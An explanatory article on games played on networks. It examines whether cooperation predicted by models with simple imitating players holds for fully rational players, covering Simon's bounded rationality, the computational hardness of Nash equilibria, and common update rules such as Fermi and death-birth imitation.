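# Bounded rationality in models of strategic agents on networks, and whether their cooperation predictions hold for rational agents

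## Games on networks and what a fully rational player is assumed to do

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A game has players, a set of actions open to each player, and payoffs, which are numbers that measure how well each player does given what everyone chose. Examples include shops competing on price and households on a street deciding who will clear the snow.

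Most people deal directly with only a few others. A network represents this as a set of points, one for each player, with links between some of them. Two players who share a link are neighbours, and a player's degree, written k, is its number of neighbours. *Games on Networks* (Jackson and Zenou, 2012), a survey of the economic literature, starts from games in which a player's payoff depends only on its own action and those of its neighbours. Players further away still matter, because they can affect the neighbours' choices through a chain of links.

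Economists usually assume that the players in such games are fully rational, meaning that they work out the best thing to do and make no mistakes. Many models of large networks instead use much simpler players, who see only their neighbours and follow a fixed rule, such as copying whoever earned most in the last round. Many of these models predict that cooperation will survive in a game where fully rational players, meeting once, would not cooperate.

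### The prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours

In the prisoner's dilemma on a network, each player either cooperates or defects, and does the same toward all its neighbours. A cooperator pays a cost c for each neighbour to give that neighbour a benefit b, where b is greater than c. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing, but still receives b from each neighbour that cooperates.

If a player has four neighbours, with b = 3 and c = 1, cooperating lowers its payoff by 4 in total. Each neighbour who cooperates raises that payoff by 3, whatever the player does.

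| Neighbours who cooperate | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 |

Defecting earns 4 more than cooperating in every row. In general, if m of the k neighbours cooperate, a cooperator earns mb − kc and a defector earns mb. The difference, kc, does not depend on m, so the player need not guess what its neighbours will do. Defecting is therefore strictly dominant, meaning that it earns more than cooperating whatever the others choose. The dilemma is that if everyone on a network of this kind reasons this way, everyone earns 0, whereas each would earn 8 if all cooperated.

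A player's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others are doing. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. If aᵢ is player i's action, a₋ᵢ is everyone else's actions and uᵢ is player i's payoff, then in equilibrium uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) for each player i and every other action aᵢ′ available to it. When the players meet only once, universal defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma on any network where everyone has at least one neighbour, whatever the size of b.

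All of this reasoning compares payoffs within a row of the table, where the neighbours' choices are fixed and only the player's own choice varies. A comparison between different players can instead favour cooperation. A cooperator whose four neighbours all cooperate earns 8, while a defector with only two cooperating neighbours earns 6. A player who copied the higher earner of the two would cooperate. Comparisons like this produce the cooperation in models where players imitate each other.

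### Games that call for guesses about others

The one-shot prisoner's dilemma requires unusually little of a rational player. Most games on networks require more, and one of Jackson and Zenou's examples shows how. In a best-shot game, each player can do something at its own expense that also benefits all its neighbours, such as buying a book that is easy to lend. Suppose Ann, Bea and Cal stand in a row, with Bea linked to the other two. Having a copy within reach is worth 10 and buying one costs 4. If Bea buys, she earns 6 and the others borrow and earn 10. None of them would gain by changing only their own choice, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for Ann and Cal each to buy a copy while Bea borrows.

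Ann therefore has to predict Bea's choice to choose well, but Bea's best choice depends partly on Cal, whom Ann never deals with. To predict Bea correctly by reasoning alone, Ann would have to know that Cal exists and how much Cal values the book, and have some reason to expect one of the two equilibria over the other.

In a repeated game, the same players play the same game round after round, and each can base its choice on what happened earlier. A strategy must therefore specify an action for every possible history. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, describes the purpose of repeated-game models as explaining cooperation, revenge and threats. Defection is no longer automatically the best choice. With the numbers in the table, a player surrounded by cooperators gains 4 by defecting today, but gives up 8 in every later round if its neighbours respond by defecting from then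 on. Whether that threat is enough to keep everyone cooperating depends on how much players care about the future and on what they can see.

Models with simple players also run for many rounds, but they are not repeated games in this sense because the players don't look ahead. A player who copies its most successful neighbour, for example, reacts to the last round without planning for the next one. Rubinstein leaves evolutionary models out of his book partly because they treat agents as automata that respond to a changing environment without deliberating.

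### What full rationality assumes

Rubinstein lists what the standard account assumes about even a single person choosing alone. The person knows every available option, has a complete ranking of them, and can do any calculation needed to find the best one, however long, without error. Their choice also doesn't change when the same options are described in different words. Finding the action with the highest payoff may take an enormous amount of work, which is easy to miss because the usual notation states it in one line.

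Rubinstein uses chess to show how far the theory of fully rational players is from real players. Early in the twentieth century, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo proved a result which implies that, with perfect play, chess always ends the same way, whether in a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. His proof also gives a method for finding the best moves, by working backward from every possible final position. This makes chess a trivial game in the theory, although no human could carry out the method.

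In a game, a fully rational player is also assumed to know the other players' payoffs and, on a network, who is linked to whom. Each player must also hold correct beliefs about what the others will do. Rubinstein points out that the standard notion of equilibrium implicitly assumes that players already know which equilibrium prevails, without explaining how they found out. The strongest version of the account also makes all of this common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. For example, to predict what Bea will do, Ann has to know that Bea is rational and that Bea knows Cal is rational.

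Hardly any of these assumptions matter in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where a player needs only to notice that cooperating lowers its payoff by the same amount whatever its neighbours do. That calculation is easy, so limited reasoning ability is a poor explanation for cooperation in that game. When simple agents cooperate in a one-shot dilemma or a series of them, they do so because their rule never has them make the calculation. The more demanding assumptions matter in repeated play, where a rational player must weigh its own long-term plans against those of other players.

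### Simon's idea of bounded rationality

Bounded rationality is decision-making under limits on computation, memory, information or foresight. The idea comes from the American social scientist Herbert Simon, whose 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* proposed replacing the perfect rationality of "economic man" with behaviour that fits the information and computing power organisms really have. He thought that human attempts at rationality were at best an "extremely crude and simplified approximation" to the rationality that game theory implies. The term "bounded rationality" dates from 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*.

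Simon's alternative began with how people search. Someone selling a house may decide that $15,000 is an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it, without estimating every offer that might arrive. Simon later called this satisficing, which means setting a standard for what is good enough, looking through the options in turn, and stopping at the first that meets it. The standard can rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce.

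Simon also tried to measure how much effort such shortcuts save, using two middle-game chess positions. Sixteen further moves, eight by each player, allow roughly 10²⁴ legal continuations. Simon looked only for a clearly winning line and checked the opponent's replies to it, which cut the number he had to examine to fewer than 100. With only two positions and one player, this is more an illustration than an experiment, but the reduction is so large that the exact figure hardly matters.

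The idea of bounded rationality came from fieldwork. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalled a study of public playgrounds in Milwaukee in the mid-1930s. Two agencies ran the playgrounds together and quarrelled constantly over how to split the budget between maintenance and play supervision. According to economics textbooks, they should have shifted money until the last dollar did equal good in both uses, but they could not, because nobody could measure how much good a dollar did in either. One administrator saw a playground as a green space in a crowded city, the other as a place for children to play with adults on hand, and each judged the budget accordingly.

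### Two reasons for using simple players

Modellers may drop the assumption of full rationality because real agents are limited, or because the model then becomes solvable. Papers often give both reasons, but they support different conclusions.

The claim that real agents are limited is empirical, so observation can count against it. In his Nobel lecture, Simon argued against economists who judged theories of choice only by their predictions about whole markets, saying that researchers can watch people decide and see which procedures they use. A modeller who justifies a rule by saying that real agents are limited needs evidence for that particular rule, because people could fall short of full rationality in many ways. Cosma Shalizi made this point in a review of Rubinstein's book, where he wrote that an ideal optimiser has one course of action open to it, while there are about as many outcomes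 for satisficers as there are ways to satisfice. Rubinstein also worried that without the constraint of full rationality, a modeller can choose among endless plausible assumptions.

In a letter of December 1996, which Rubinstein printed at the end of the book, Simon complained that economics had enough models and lacked the evidence to tell which were worth building. Rubinstein replied that he wanted to work out the logic of principles that might guide a decision-maker, not to predict behaviour, so a principle only had to sound reasonable. On this view, a network model with imitating players can be worth having even if nobody imitates in quite that way, because it shows what imitation would lead to.

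A model that is easy to solve is convenient for the modeller, but its solvability isn't evidence of how anyone thinks. Simon gave an example from his work on a company that must plan production without being able to foresee its sales. The full problem was too hard to compute, so he and his colleagues assumed that all the company's costs followed a quadratic formula, which made the best plan a simple linear rule. That plan was optimal for the simplified company and, at best, satisfactory for the real one. Modellers of networks have a similar reason to simplify, because the best plans of rational players on a large network can be extremely hard to compute, while a copying rule takes only a few comparisons per player per round.

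Jackson and Zenou also start from the complexity of networks, but most of the work they survey restricts the game instead of simplifying the player, who remains rational. One branch studies games in which acting becomes more attractive as more neighbours act. Another assumes that players do not know exactly whom they will meet, which makes the problem easier because a player only has to consider how often it will encounter each kind of behaviour.

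A model may assume bounded rationality because real agents have limited reasoning or because the assumption makes the model easier to analyse. These reasons are easy to confuse, because Simon's limited agents simplify too. A chess player ignores most continuations because a move is due, whereas a modeller leaves out most of the player's reasoning because the equations would otherwise be too hard to solve. A rule chosen because it is easy to analyse may not resemble how anyone thinks, and a realistic rule may be no easier to analyse than full rationality.

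Some predictions hardly depend on how rational the players are assumed to be. The economist Gary Becker, whom Simon quoted on this point, showed in 1962 that a wide range of decision rules, including quite irrational ones, lead people to buy less of a good when its price rises, largely because the higher price reduces what they can afford. A modeller interested only in that result can safely use whichever of these rules is easiest to work with.

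The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1992 study in which Martin Nowak and Robert May found that cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma could emerge among neighbouring players with neither memory nor foresight. Players who calculate their best response would all defect in a single round of the same game, with the same neighbours and payoffs. It is therefore unclear whether cooperation among simple agents in the model is evidence about how rational agents would behave.

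## Why full rationality makes network models hard to solve

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a rational player can see that defecting is better just by comparing payoffs. Most other games on networks are much harder for the players and for a modeller trying to predict what they will do. There can be too many payoffs to write down, and finding an equilibrium can take too long even for a computer. A game may also have so many equilibria that finding one doesn't help much in predicting what will happen.

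### Describing the game

Game theorists usually describe a game with a payoff table, which lists what every player earns under every combination of actions. If n players have two actions each, there are 2ⁿ combinations, so the table has n × 2ⁿ entries. That is 24 entries for three players and about 1.3 × 10³² for a hundred, far more than any computer can store.

On a network, most of these entries are redundant, because a player's payoff depends only on its own action and those of its neighbours. Kearns, Littman and Singh (2013) therefore proposed the graphical game in *Graphical Models for Game Theory*, which first appeared in 2001. A graphical game consists of a network and one small table per player, covering only those actions. A player with four neighbours needs 2⁵ = 32 entries, so a hundred such players need 3,200. One of the paper's examples is a group of salespeople who compete only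 with colleagues in adjacent regions.

The saving disappears if even one player has many neighbours, because the size of a graphical game grows exponentially with its largest neighbourhood, as *Pure Nash Equilibria* (2010) points out. A hub with 99 neighbours needs a table of 2¹⁰⁰ entries. Regular payoffs solve this problem too. In the prisoner's dilemma, the hub's payoff depends only on its own action and how many neighbours cooperate, so a table of 200 entries is enough, and the formula from the previous section is shorter still. Modellers can usually handle the size of a game this way without making the players less rational.

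### Why equilibria are hard to find

Some games have no equilibrium unless the players randomise. In the best-shot game from the previous section, having a copy of a book within reach is worth 10 and buying one costs 4. Suppose Ann can borrow only from Bea, Bea only from Cal, and Cal only from Ann. If Ann buys, Cal borrows from her. Bea then has nobody to borrow from and buys, so Ann would do better to borrow from Bea. Assuming that Ann doesn't buy leads to a similar contradiction. The players are in equilibrium if each buys with probability 0.6, because trying to borrow is then worth 6 on average, the same as buying. A plan that gives each action a probability is called a mixed strategy.

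In 1951 John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. His proof relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which implies that any continuous function from a cube to itself leaves at least one point fixed. Brouwer's original proof gives no method for finding that point. For the next half-century, researchers looked without success for a fast general method of finding equilibria.

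"Fast" here means polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, n. Roughgarden (2009), in *Computing Equilibria*, explains why computer scientists use this definition. When computers become twice as fast, a polynomial-time method can handle problems that are larger by a constant factor, while a method that takes 2ⁿ steps can only go from, say, n = 30 to n = 31.

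Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that all amount to following a path. Each problem can be represented as an enormous collection of points joined by one-way arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. One known point has an arrow out and none in. The path from that point can never loop back on itself, because the first point cannot have an incoming arrow and every later point already has its one. There are finitely many points, so the path must end. The task is to find an end of this path or of any other.

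This would be easy with a map of all the points, but we have only a short program that computes which points come just before and after any given point. If each point is labeled with 100 binary digits, there may be 2¹⁰⁰ points, and following the arrows one at a time could take almost that many steps.

Finding an equilibrium is a problem of this kind. For two players, the standard Lemke–Howson algorithm moves from one pair of candidate strategies to the next along such a path, which can be exponentially long. "Complete" means that the translation also works in the other direction, so any problem in PPAD can be translated into a game whose equilibria give its solution. A fast method for finding equilibria would therefore solve every problem in the class quickly, including finding Brouwer fixed points. The better-known notion of NP-completeness doesn't fit here, because NP-complete problems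 get much of their difficulty from the possibility that no solution exists, and Nash proved that an equilibrium always exists.

### How networks enter the proof

Daskalakis and his co-authors built their hard games as graphical games. They used each player's probability of choosing one of two actions as a coordinate between 0 and 1, so three players represent a point in a cube. They added small groups of players, called gadgets, whose incentives force one player's probability to equal the result of a calculation on the others'.

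The simplest kind of gadget copies a number, such as the probability that Dan acts. To make Fay act with the same probability, the gadget adds a third player, Eve, who bets on either Dan or Fay and wins 1 if that person acts. Fay wins 1 if she acts while Eve bets on Dan, or if she stays idle while Eve bets on Fay. If Fay were more likely to act than Dan, Eve would always bet on Fay, so Fay would do best never to act. If Fay were less likely to act than Dan, Eve would always bet on Dan, so Fay would do best always to act. Both cases are contradictions, so the two probabilities must be equal in equilibrium.

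Other gadgets add or compare numbers, and together they can compute the function whose fixed point we want to find. The result affects the incentives of the three original players, who are in equilibrium only if their point is a fixed point of the function. The last step of the proof turns the network into a three-player game in which each player chooses for many members of the network. A few months after the proof began to circulate, Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng showed that two players are enough.

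Finding an equilibrium of a game on a network is PPAD-complete even if every player has only two actions and at most three neighbours. Kearns and his co-authors had already suspected that having few neighbours would not make the problem easy. Their fast method finds approximate equilibria on trees, which are networks without loops. If Ann, Bea and Cal stand in a row and can lend in both directions, Ann and Cal each give Bea a list of their best replies to everything she might do. Bea then looks for a choice that is her own best response to the replies it would bring. In a larger tree, the lists pass from the outermost players inward. The method doesn't work directly on most social networks because they have many loops, so a player's choice can affect their neighbours by more than one route.

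Accepting an approximate equilibrium doesn't remove the difficulty either. Suppose each player has two actions and all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If every player chooses by tossing a coin, no player can gain more than ½ on average by switching to a single action, so the result is a ½-approximate equilibrium. Argyrios Deligkas and co-authors showed that finding an approximate equilibrium with any better guarantee is PPAD-hard in two-action graphical games, a result that Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*.

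A modeller could also require only some of the players to choose well. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) gives a method that achieves this for at least about three-quarters of the players on networks where at most two others affect each player's payoff. But if the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is true, then on some networks of degree three it is PPAD-hard to find even a rough equilibrium in which a small fixed share of the players may choose badly. A 2026 OpenAI preprint reports a proof of the conjecture.

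### Can a market find what a computer cannot?

Daskalakis and his co-authors concluded from their result that "if your laptop can't find it, then, probably, neither can the market." Economists use Nash equilibrium to predict how people will behave. If no efficient method for finding an equilibrium exists, the prediction requires groups of people to do something that computers cannot do efficiently.

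Roughgarden fills in a step of this argument. However clever the people in a group are, if a computer can simulate each person's decisions with reasonable effort, it can also simulate the whole group by working through their interactions one after another. Simulating a group that reliably reached equilibrium in a reasonable number of interactions would then be a fast algorithm for finding equilibria.

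This is a reason to doubt full rationality that has nothing to do with the modeller's convenience. But it doesn't show what people do when they fail to reach an equilibrium, so it gives no reason to favour copying successful neighbours over any other simple rule.

### Too many equilibria

Some games have equilibria that are easy to find but too numerous to give a useful prediction. The standard example is the best-shot game with two-way lending. *Optimal equilibria of the best shot game* (2010) studies a version in which a player contributes in equilibrium if none of its neighbours does, and otherwise contributes nothing. In the book example, two neighbours therefore never both buy, since either could save 4 by borrowing from the other. Everyone who doesn't buy also has a neighbour who does, since otherwise they would gain 6 by buying.

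A set of points in a network is an independent set if no two of them share a link, and a maximal independent set if adding any other point would break this rule. The possible sets of buyers in an equilibrium are exactly the maximal independent sets. *Mapping Game Theory to Quantum Systems* (2025) traces this result to Yann Bramoullé and Rachel Kranton, who proved it for a more general model of public goods on networks.

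Even very simple networks have more than one such set. In a star, a hub has links to several players who have no links to one another. With four outer players, there are two equilibria without randomising:

| Who buys | Hub's payoff | Each outer player's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hub | 6 | 10 | 46 |
| The four outer players | 10 | 6 | 34 |

The first equilibrium is better for the group, but the hub prefers the second, and the definition of equilibrium does not determine which one to expect.

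The number of equilibria grows quickly with the size of the network. Suppose 100 players stand in a ring, each with two neighbours. In equilibrium, one or two players who don't buy stand between each buyer and the next. Every arrangement that fits this rule is an equilibrium, and there are more than 1.6 trillion of them. The number of buyers ranges from 34 to 50, so the theory doesn't predict how many books the group will own. The problem is worse in repeated games, which a later section covers.

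### Players who know only their degree

One way to narrow the predictions is to assume that players know less. In a 2010 paper that defined the best-shot game on networks, Andrea Galeotti and co-authors studied players who know their own degree (how many neighbours they have) and how common each degree is, but not who is linked to whom. A player can then base its choice only on its own degree. Such models usually also assume that players with the same degree follow the same strategy.

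Suppose that in a large network with random links, four-fifths of the players have one neighbour and the rest have four. Players with four neighbours are rarer, but each has four times as many links, so any given neighbour is equally likely to be of either kind. In one equilibrium, the players with one neighbour buy and those with four don't. A player with one neighbour has an even chance of borrowing a copy, so not buying is worth 5 on average, less than the payoff of 6 from buying. A player with four neighbours will fail to find a copy only if all of them also have four neighbours, which has a 1 in 16 chance. Not buying is therefore worth about 9.4 to that player, more than the 6 from buying.

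The opposite arrangement is not an equilibrium. If only the players with four neighbours bought, a player with one neighbour would again have an even chance of borrowing and would rather buy. Mixed strategies add no other equilibria here, so the theory's only prediction is that the people with few connections buy the books. Galeotti and co-authors found more generally that when one person's contribution makes a neighbour's less useful, players with more neighbours contribute no more than players with fewer.

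The prediction is sharper because the players can't respond to facts that would matter to them. One in 16 of the players with four neighbours ends up with no copy, either their own or a neighbour's, and half of those with one neighbour buy a book that they could have borrowed. Many would choose differently if they could see their neighbours' choices, so the outcome is usually not an equilibrium of the game in which everyone knows the network. The assumption that players can't see these facts suits a choice that people make before they know their contacts' plans, but is less convincing for friends who talk to each other.

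Limited information also doesn't help in every game. If a messaging app is worth having only when a player's neighbours use it, then everyone using it and nobody using it can both be equilibria, however little the players know about the network. The players in these models know less than the standard account assumes, but they still have to calculate perfectly from what they know.

### How far the difficulty justifies simpler players

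PPAD-completeness concerns the worst case. It implies that a fast method for solving every game is unlikely to exist, but leaves open whether the games that interest economists are among the hard ones. Networks of friends or firms may look nothing like the networks of arithmetic gadgets used in the hardness proofs. Roughgarden accepts this objection and recommends working out which restricted kinds of game are easy to solve instead of relying on results about games in general.

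An equilibrium of the best-shot game with two-way lending is easy to find. According to *Classifying Convergence Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games* (2021), players who take turns choosing their best response to their neighbours reach an equilibrium within two rounds, wherever they start. Which equilibrium they reach depends on who moves first. In the star with four outer players, if nobody starts with a book and the players move in random order, the hub buys only if it moves first, which happens one time in five. A simple rule like this saves effort and also gives a probability for each equilibrium. But those probabilities depend on the order in which people move, so the modeller needs evidence about that order.

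Finding an equilibrium of the best-shot game is easy when lending works in both directions, but *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks* (2021) proves that it is PPAD-hard when lending works in only one direction.

Two results from 2026 show that finding an equilibrium can be hard even in games with a good deal of structure. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan, 2026) studies networks where the two players on each link always receive the same payoff from it. Whenever a player in such a game switches to a better action, the total payoff over all the links rises by exactly that player's gain. The total can't rise forever, so the players must eventually reach an equilibrium, but this may take an enormous number of switches. Earlier work had shown that finding an equilibrium without randomising is as hard as any problem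 that can be solved by this kind of step-by-step improvement. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan proved that the problem doesn't become easy when mixed strategies are allowed, because finding any equilibrium is then as hard as every problem that belongs to both PPAD and the step-by-step class.

The other result concerns games in which acting becomes more attractive as others act, one of the branches that Jackson and Zenou survey. With two actions, an equilibrium is easy to find. If nobody acts at first and people join one at a time whenever they would gain by it, nobody who has joined will want to leave, because later arrivals only make acting more attractive. The process therefore reaches an equilibrium after at most n steps. Equilibria can be hard to find when players choose among a huge number of levels of effort. Finding one in these games is equivalent to finding a Tarski fixed point, and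 *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) proves the claim in its title.

All these results assume that PPAD problems lack fast algorithms, which nobody has proved. A proof would also settle whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. That question was still open in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026). Even a proof that P and NP differ might not be enough, since PPAD problems could be easy while the hardest problems in NP are not.

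The best evidence that PPAD is hard comes from cryptography. Batziou and colleagues review a line of work, beginning in 2015, showing that a fast method for PPAD problems would break various cryptographic tools. The 2015 result assumed a powerful technique for scrambling programs to hide how they work. A 2026 result assumes only that a particular problem about lattices (regular grids of points) is hard.

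In 2026, preprints by OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude reported refutations of a related assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, which is widely used and concerns how long it takes to solve a standard NP-complete problem. Deng and colleagues explain that these results do not directly contradict the version of the hypothesis for PPAD, because it already allows for time savings of the size that the preprints report.

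Another objection is that Nash equilibrium may be the wrong standard of rational play. In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, a mediator draws a combination of actions from a publicly known distribution and privately tells each player which action to take. No player gains by disobeying if the others obey. In the star, the mediator could toss a coin to decide whether the hub or the outer players should buy, and everyone would expect to earn 8.

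Correlated equilibria are often much easier to compute. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2008 algorithm that finds one quickly in large games if each player has a manageable number of strategies and expected payoffs are easy to calculate when players randomise independently. A graphical game with two actions and degree 4 meets both conditions, since an expected payoff is a sum over at most 32 cases. Players can also approach a correlated equilibrium without a mediator if they keep adjusting their play so that, in hindsight, they would have gained little by replacing one action with another.

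This weakens the argument that rational play on a network is too hard to compute, at least when each player chooses once from a few actions. It applies less clearly to repeated games, where a strategy is a plan for every way the game could go. With two actions and two rounds, a player with four neighbours has 2³³ plans, or about 8.6 billion, because each plan specifies a first action and then a second action for each of the 32 possible outcomes of the first round. Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues proved that when strategies are rich enough, finding even an approximate correlated equilibrium can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026) proved in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* that the task is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium in games that unfold over several moves, but whether it is easier remains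 open.

Correlated equilibria also do not solve the problem of multiple equilibria. There are at least as many of them as Nash equilibria, because every random draw among Nash equilibria is itself a correlated equilibrium. They also do not help explain cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because no mediator could persuade a rational player to cooperate when defecting earns more whatever the others do.

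In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is strictly dominant, imitation takes more work than rational play, since a player with four neighbours has to learn what each of them earned and compare those payoffs with its own. The modeller also has more to do, because the outcome depends on who starts out cooperating and where they are on the network. Replacing rational players with imitators in this game changes the prediction without saving any computation, so the difficulty of finding equilibria in other games can't justify the replacement.

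## The simple rules that replace full rationality

Copying successful neighbours is one of several rules that modellers give to simple players. In most of these models, everyone plays a game with their neighbours, and then one or more players can change their action before the next round. The update rule determines which action they choose. Some rules use only the player's own payoff, while others use the neighbours' payoffs or actions.

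These rules can lead a player to opposite choices in the same position. Suppose Gil plays a prisoner's dilemma with b = 5 and c = 1. He cooperates, as do his neighbours Hana and Ivo, while his neighbours Jo and Kit defect. Each of these neighbours has four neighbours, including Gil.

| Player | Action | Cooperating neighbours | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gil | Cooperates | 2 | 6 |
| Hana | Cooperates | 3 | 11 |
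| Ivo | Cooperates | 2 | 6 |
| Jo | Defects | 2 | 10 |
| Kit | Defects | 1 | 5 |

If Gil had defected, he would have received the same 10 from Hana and Ivo and saved the cost of 4. The rules below are ordered roughly by how much Gil has to know and work out, from least to most.

### Comparing a payoff with a target

A player following an aspiration rule looks only at their own payoff π from the last round and compares it with a target α, the aspiration level. In the strict version, which game theorists call win-stay, lose-shift, a player who reaches the target repeats the action, and a player who falls short switches to the other. Gil, who cooperated last round, cooperates again if his target is 5 and defects if it is 8. The idea resembles Simon's satisficing.

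Most models add some randomness. A common formula for the probability of switching is

1 / (1 + exp(−β(α − π)))

where β sets how strongly the payoff affects the decision. If β = 0, Gil tosses a coin. As β grows, the rule approaches the strict version. With β = 1, Gil switches with a probability of 88% if his target is 8 and 27% if it is 5.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2021) write in *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* that aspiration rules suit people who cannot observe others' payoffs, do not trust what they observe, or would have to pay too much to find out. They also note that these rules resemble reinforcement learning, in which an agent becomes more likely to repeat actions that have worked well.

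An aspiration rule is flawed because the player never compares the two actions. For example, a defector whose neighbours all defect earns 0. If her target payoff is 1, she is dissatisfied and switches to cooperating, which earns her −4. Aguilar-Janita, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperation, satisfaction, and rationality in social games on complex networks*, call players fully rational if they follow an aspiration rule without randomness. This is a much weaker sense of "rational" than the one economists use, because such a player may switch to an action that is worse whatever her neighbours do.

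### Copying one neighbour

Under the Fermi rule, the player picks one neighbour at random and compares payoffs. If πᵢ is the player's own payoff and πⱼ the neighbour's, the probability of copying the neighbour's action is

1 / (1 + exp(−β(πⱼ − πᵢ)))

The name comes from a physics formula with the same shape. Szabó and Tőke used this rule for players on a grid in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, and described them as needing "less intelligence" than the players in Nowak and May's model, who copy the best earner around them.

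Gil picks one of his four neighbours at random. With β = 1, he has a 98% chance of copying Jo if he picks her, because she earned 4 more than he did, and a 27% chance of copying Kit, who earned less than he did, if he picks Kit. Copying Hana or Ivo would change nothing, so the overall probability that he defects is 31%.

Many mathematical results assume weak selection, which means that payoffs only slightly affect who copies whom. In the Fermi rule, β is then close to 0. With β = 0.01, Gil defects with probability 25.2%, compared with 25% if he ignored payoffs.

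The replicator rule, or proportional imitation, also has the player look at one random neighbour, but the player never copies someone who did worse. If the neighbour did better, the probability of copying is

(πⱼ − πᵢ) / Φ

where Φ is a constant large enough to keep the result from exceeding 1. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, set it to the largest possible difference between two players' payoffs. With four neighbours, a defector can earn as much as 20 and a cooperator as little as −4, so Φ = 24. Gil would copy Jo with probability 4/24 if he picked her, which happens one time in four, so he defects with probability 1/24. In a variant that has him check all his neighbours at once, the figure is about 15%.

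The rule's name comes from the replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978 to describe how faster-reproducing types spread. Consider a large well-mixed population, in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Let x be the share of players who cooperate, and let f_C and f_D be the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. If everyone follows the replicator rule, x changes at a rate proportional to

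x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D)

The factor x(1 − x) appears because players can change their action only after meeting someone who uses the other action. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, credit Dirk Helbing with first showing that imitation could produce this equation.

In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, Schlag (1996) argues that a person with limited abilities should choose this rule. He considered people who choose repeatedly between actions with uncertain payoffs. Each person sees what one other person did and earned, and remembers nothing from earlier rounds. Schlag looked for rules that never lower a person's expected payoff, whatever the actions pay. He proved that such rules change actions only by imitation, and that the best of them is a form of proportional imitation.

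Imitation can spread the worse action if people ignore how much better the other person did. Suppose a safe action always pays 5, and a risky one pays 6 four times out of five and otherwise nothing, or 4.8 on average. People who always copy someone who did better would switch from safe to risky 80% of the time when they met a user of the risky action, but from risky to safe only 20% of the time when they met a user of the safe one. Most would end up with the worse action. Under proportional imitation with Φ = 6, they would switch from safe to risky about 13% of the time and from risky to safe about 17% of the time, so the better action would spread.

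Schlag's argument depends on an action having the same expected payoff for everyone who uses it, which is not true on a network. Hana and Ivo both cooperated, but she earned 11 and he earned 6 because she had one more cooperating neighbour. Gil can copy Hana's action but not her neighbours, so he can learn little from her payoff about what he would earn. Proportional imitation is still simple and well defined on a network, but Schlag's proof doesn't show that it is a good way to choose there.

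### Copying with information about every neighbour

Death-birth updating started as a model of reproduction. A randomly chosen individual dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place with their offspring. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, define an individual's fitness as 1 + wπ, where w is the intensity of selection. Neighbour j fills the place with probability

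(1 + wπⱼ) / (the sum of 1 + wπ over all the neighbours)

They also describe the rule as a kind of learning, in which a random individual reconsiders and adopts one of its neighbours' strategies with these probabilities.

If w = 0.01, the fitnesses of Hana, Ivo, Jo and Kit are 1.11, 1.06, 1.10 and 1.05, so Gil defects with probability 2.15/4.32, or 49.8%. His own payoff has no effect. That makes sense if Gil has died and someone else's offspring replaces him, but it is an odd description of learning, because he is as likely to give up his action after an excellent round as after a terrible one.

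Authors use "death-birth" for more than one rule. In *Evolutionary game theory*, Roca and colleagues use it for a rule that includes the player among the candidates and measures payoffs from the lowest possible one. Under that rule, Gil defects with a probability of about 40%.

The death-birth and Fermi rules are closely related, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) show in *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information*. They define a player's fitness as F = exp(βπ), which is nearly the same as 1 + βπ when β is small. The player sees s randomly chosen neighbours and puts a weight θ on its own result. The probability of copying neighbour j, if j is one of those it sees, is

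(1 − θ)Fⱼ / ((1 − θ) × (the sum of F over those s neighbours) + θsFᵢ)

Death-birth updating and the Fermi rule differ only in how many neighbours a player sees (s) and how much its own payoff counts (θ). In death-birth updating, the player sees all its neighbours and θ = 0. In the Fermi rule, s = 1 and θ = ½. A later section shows that this difference can decide whether cooperation spreads.

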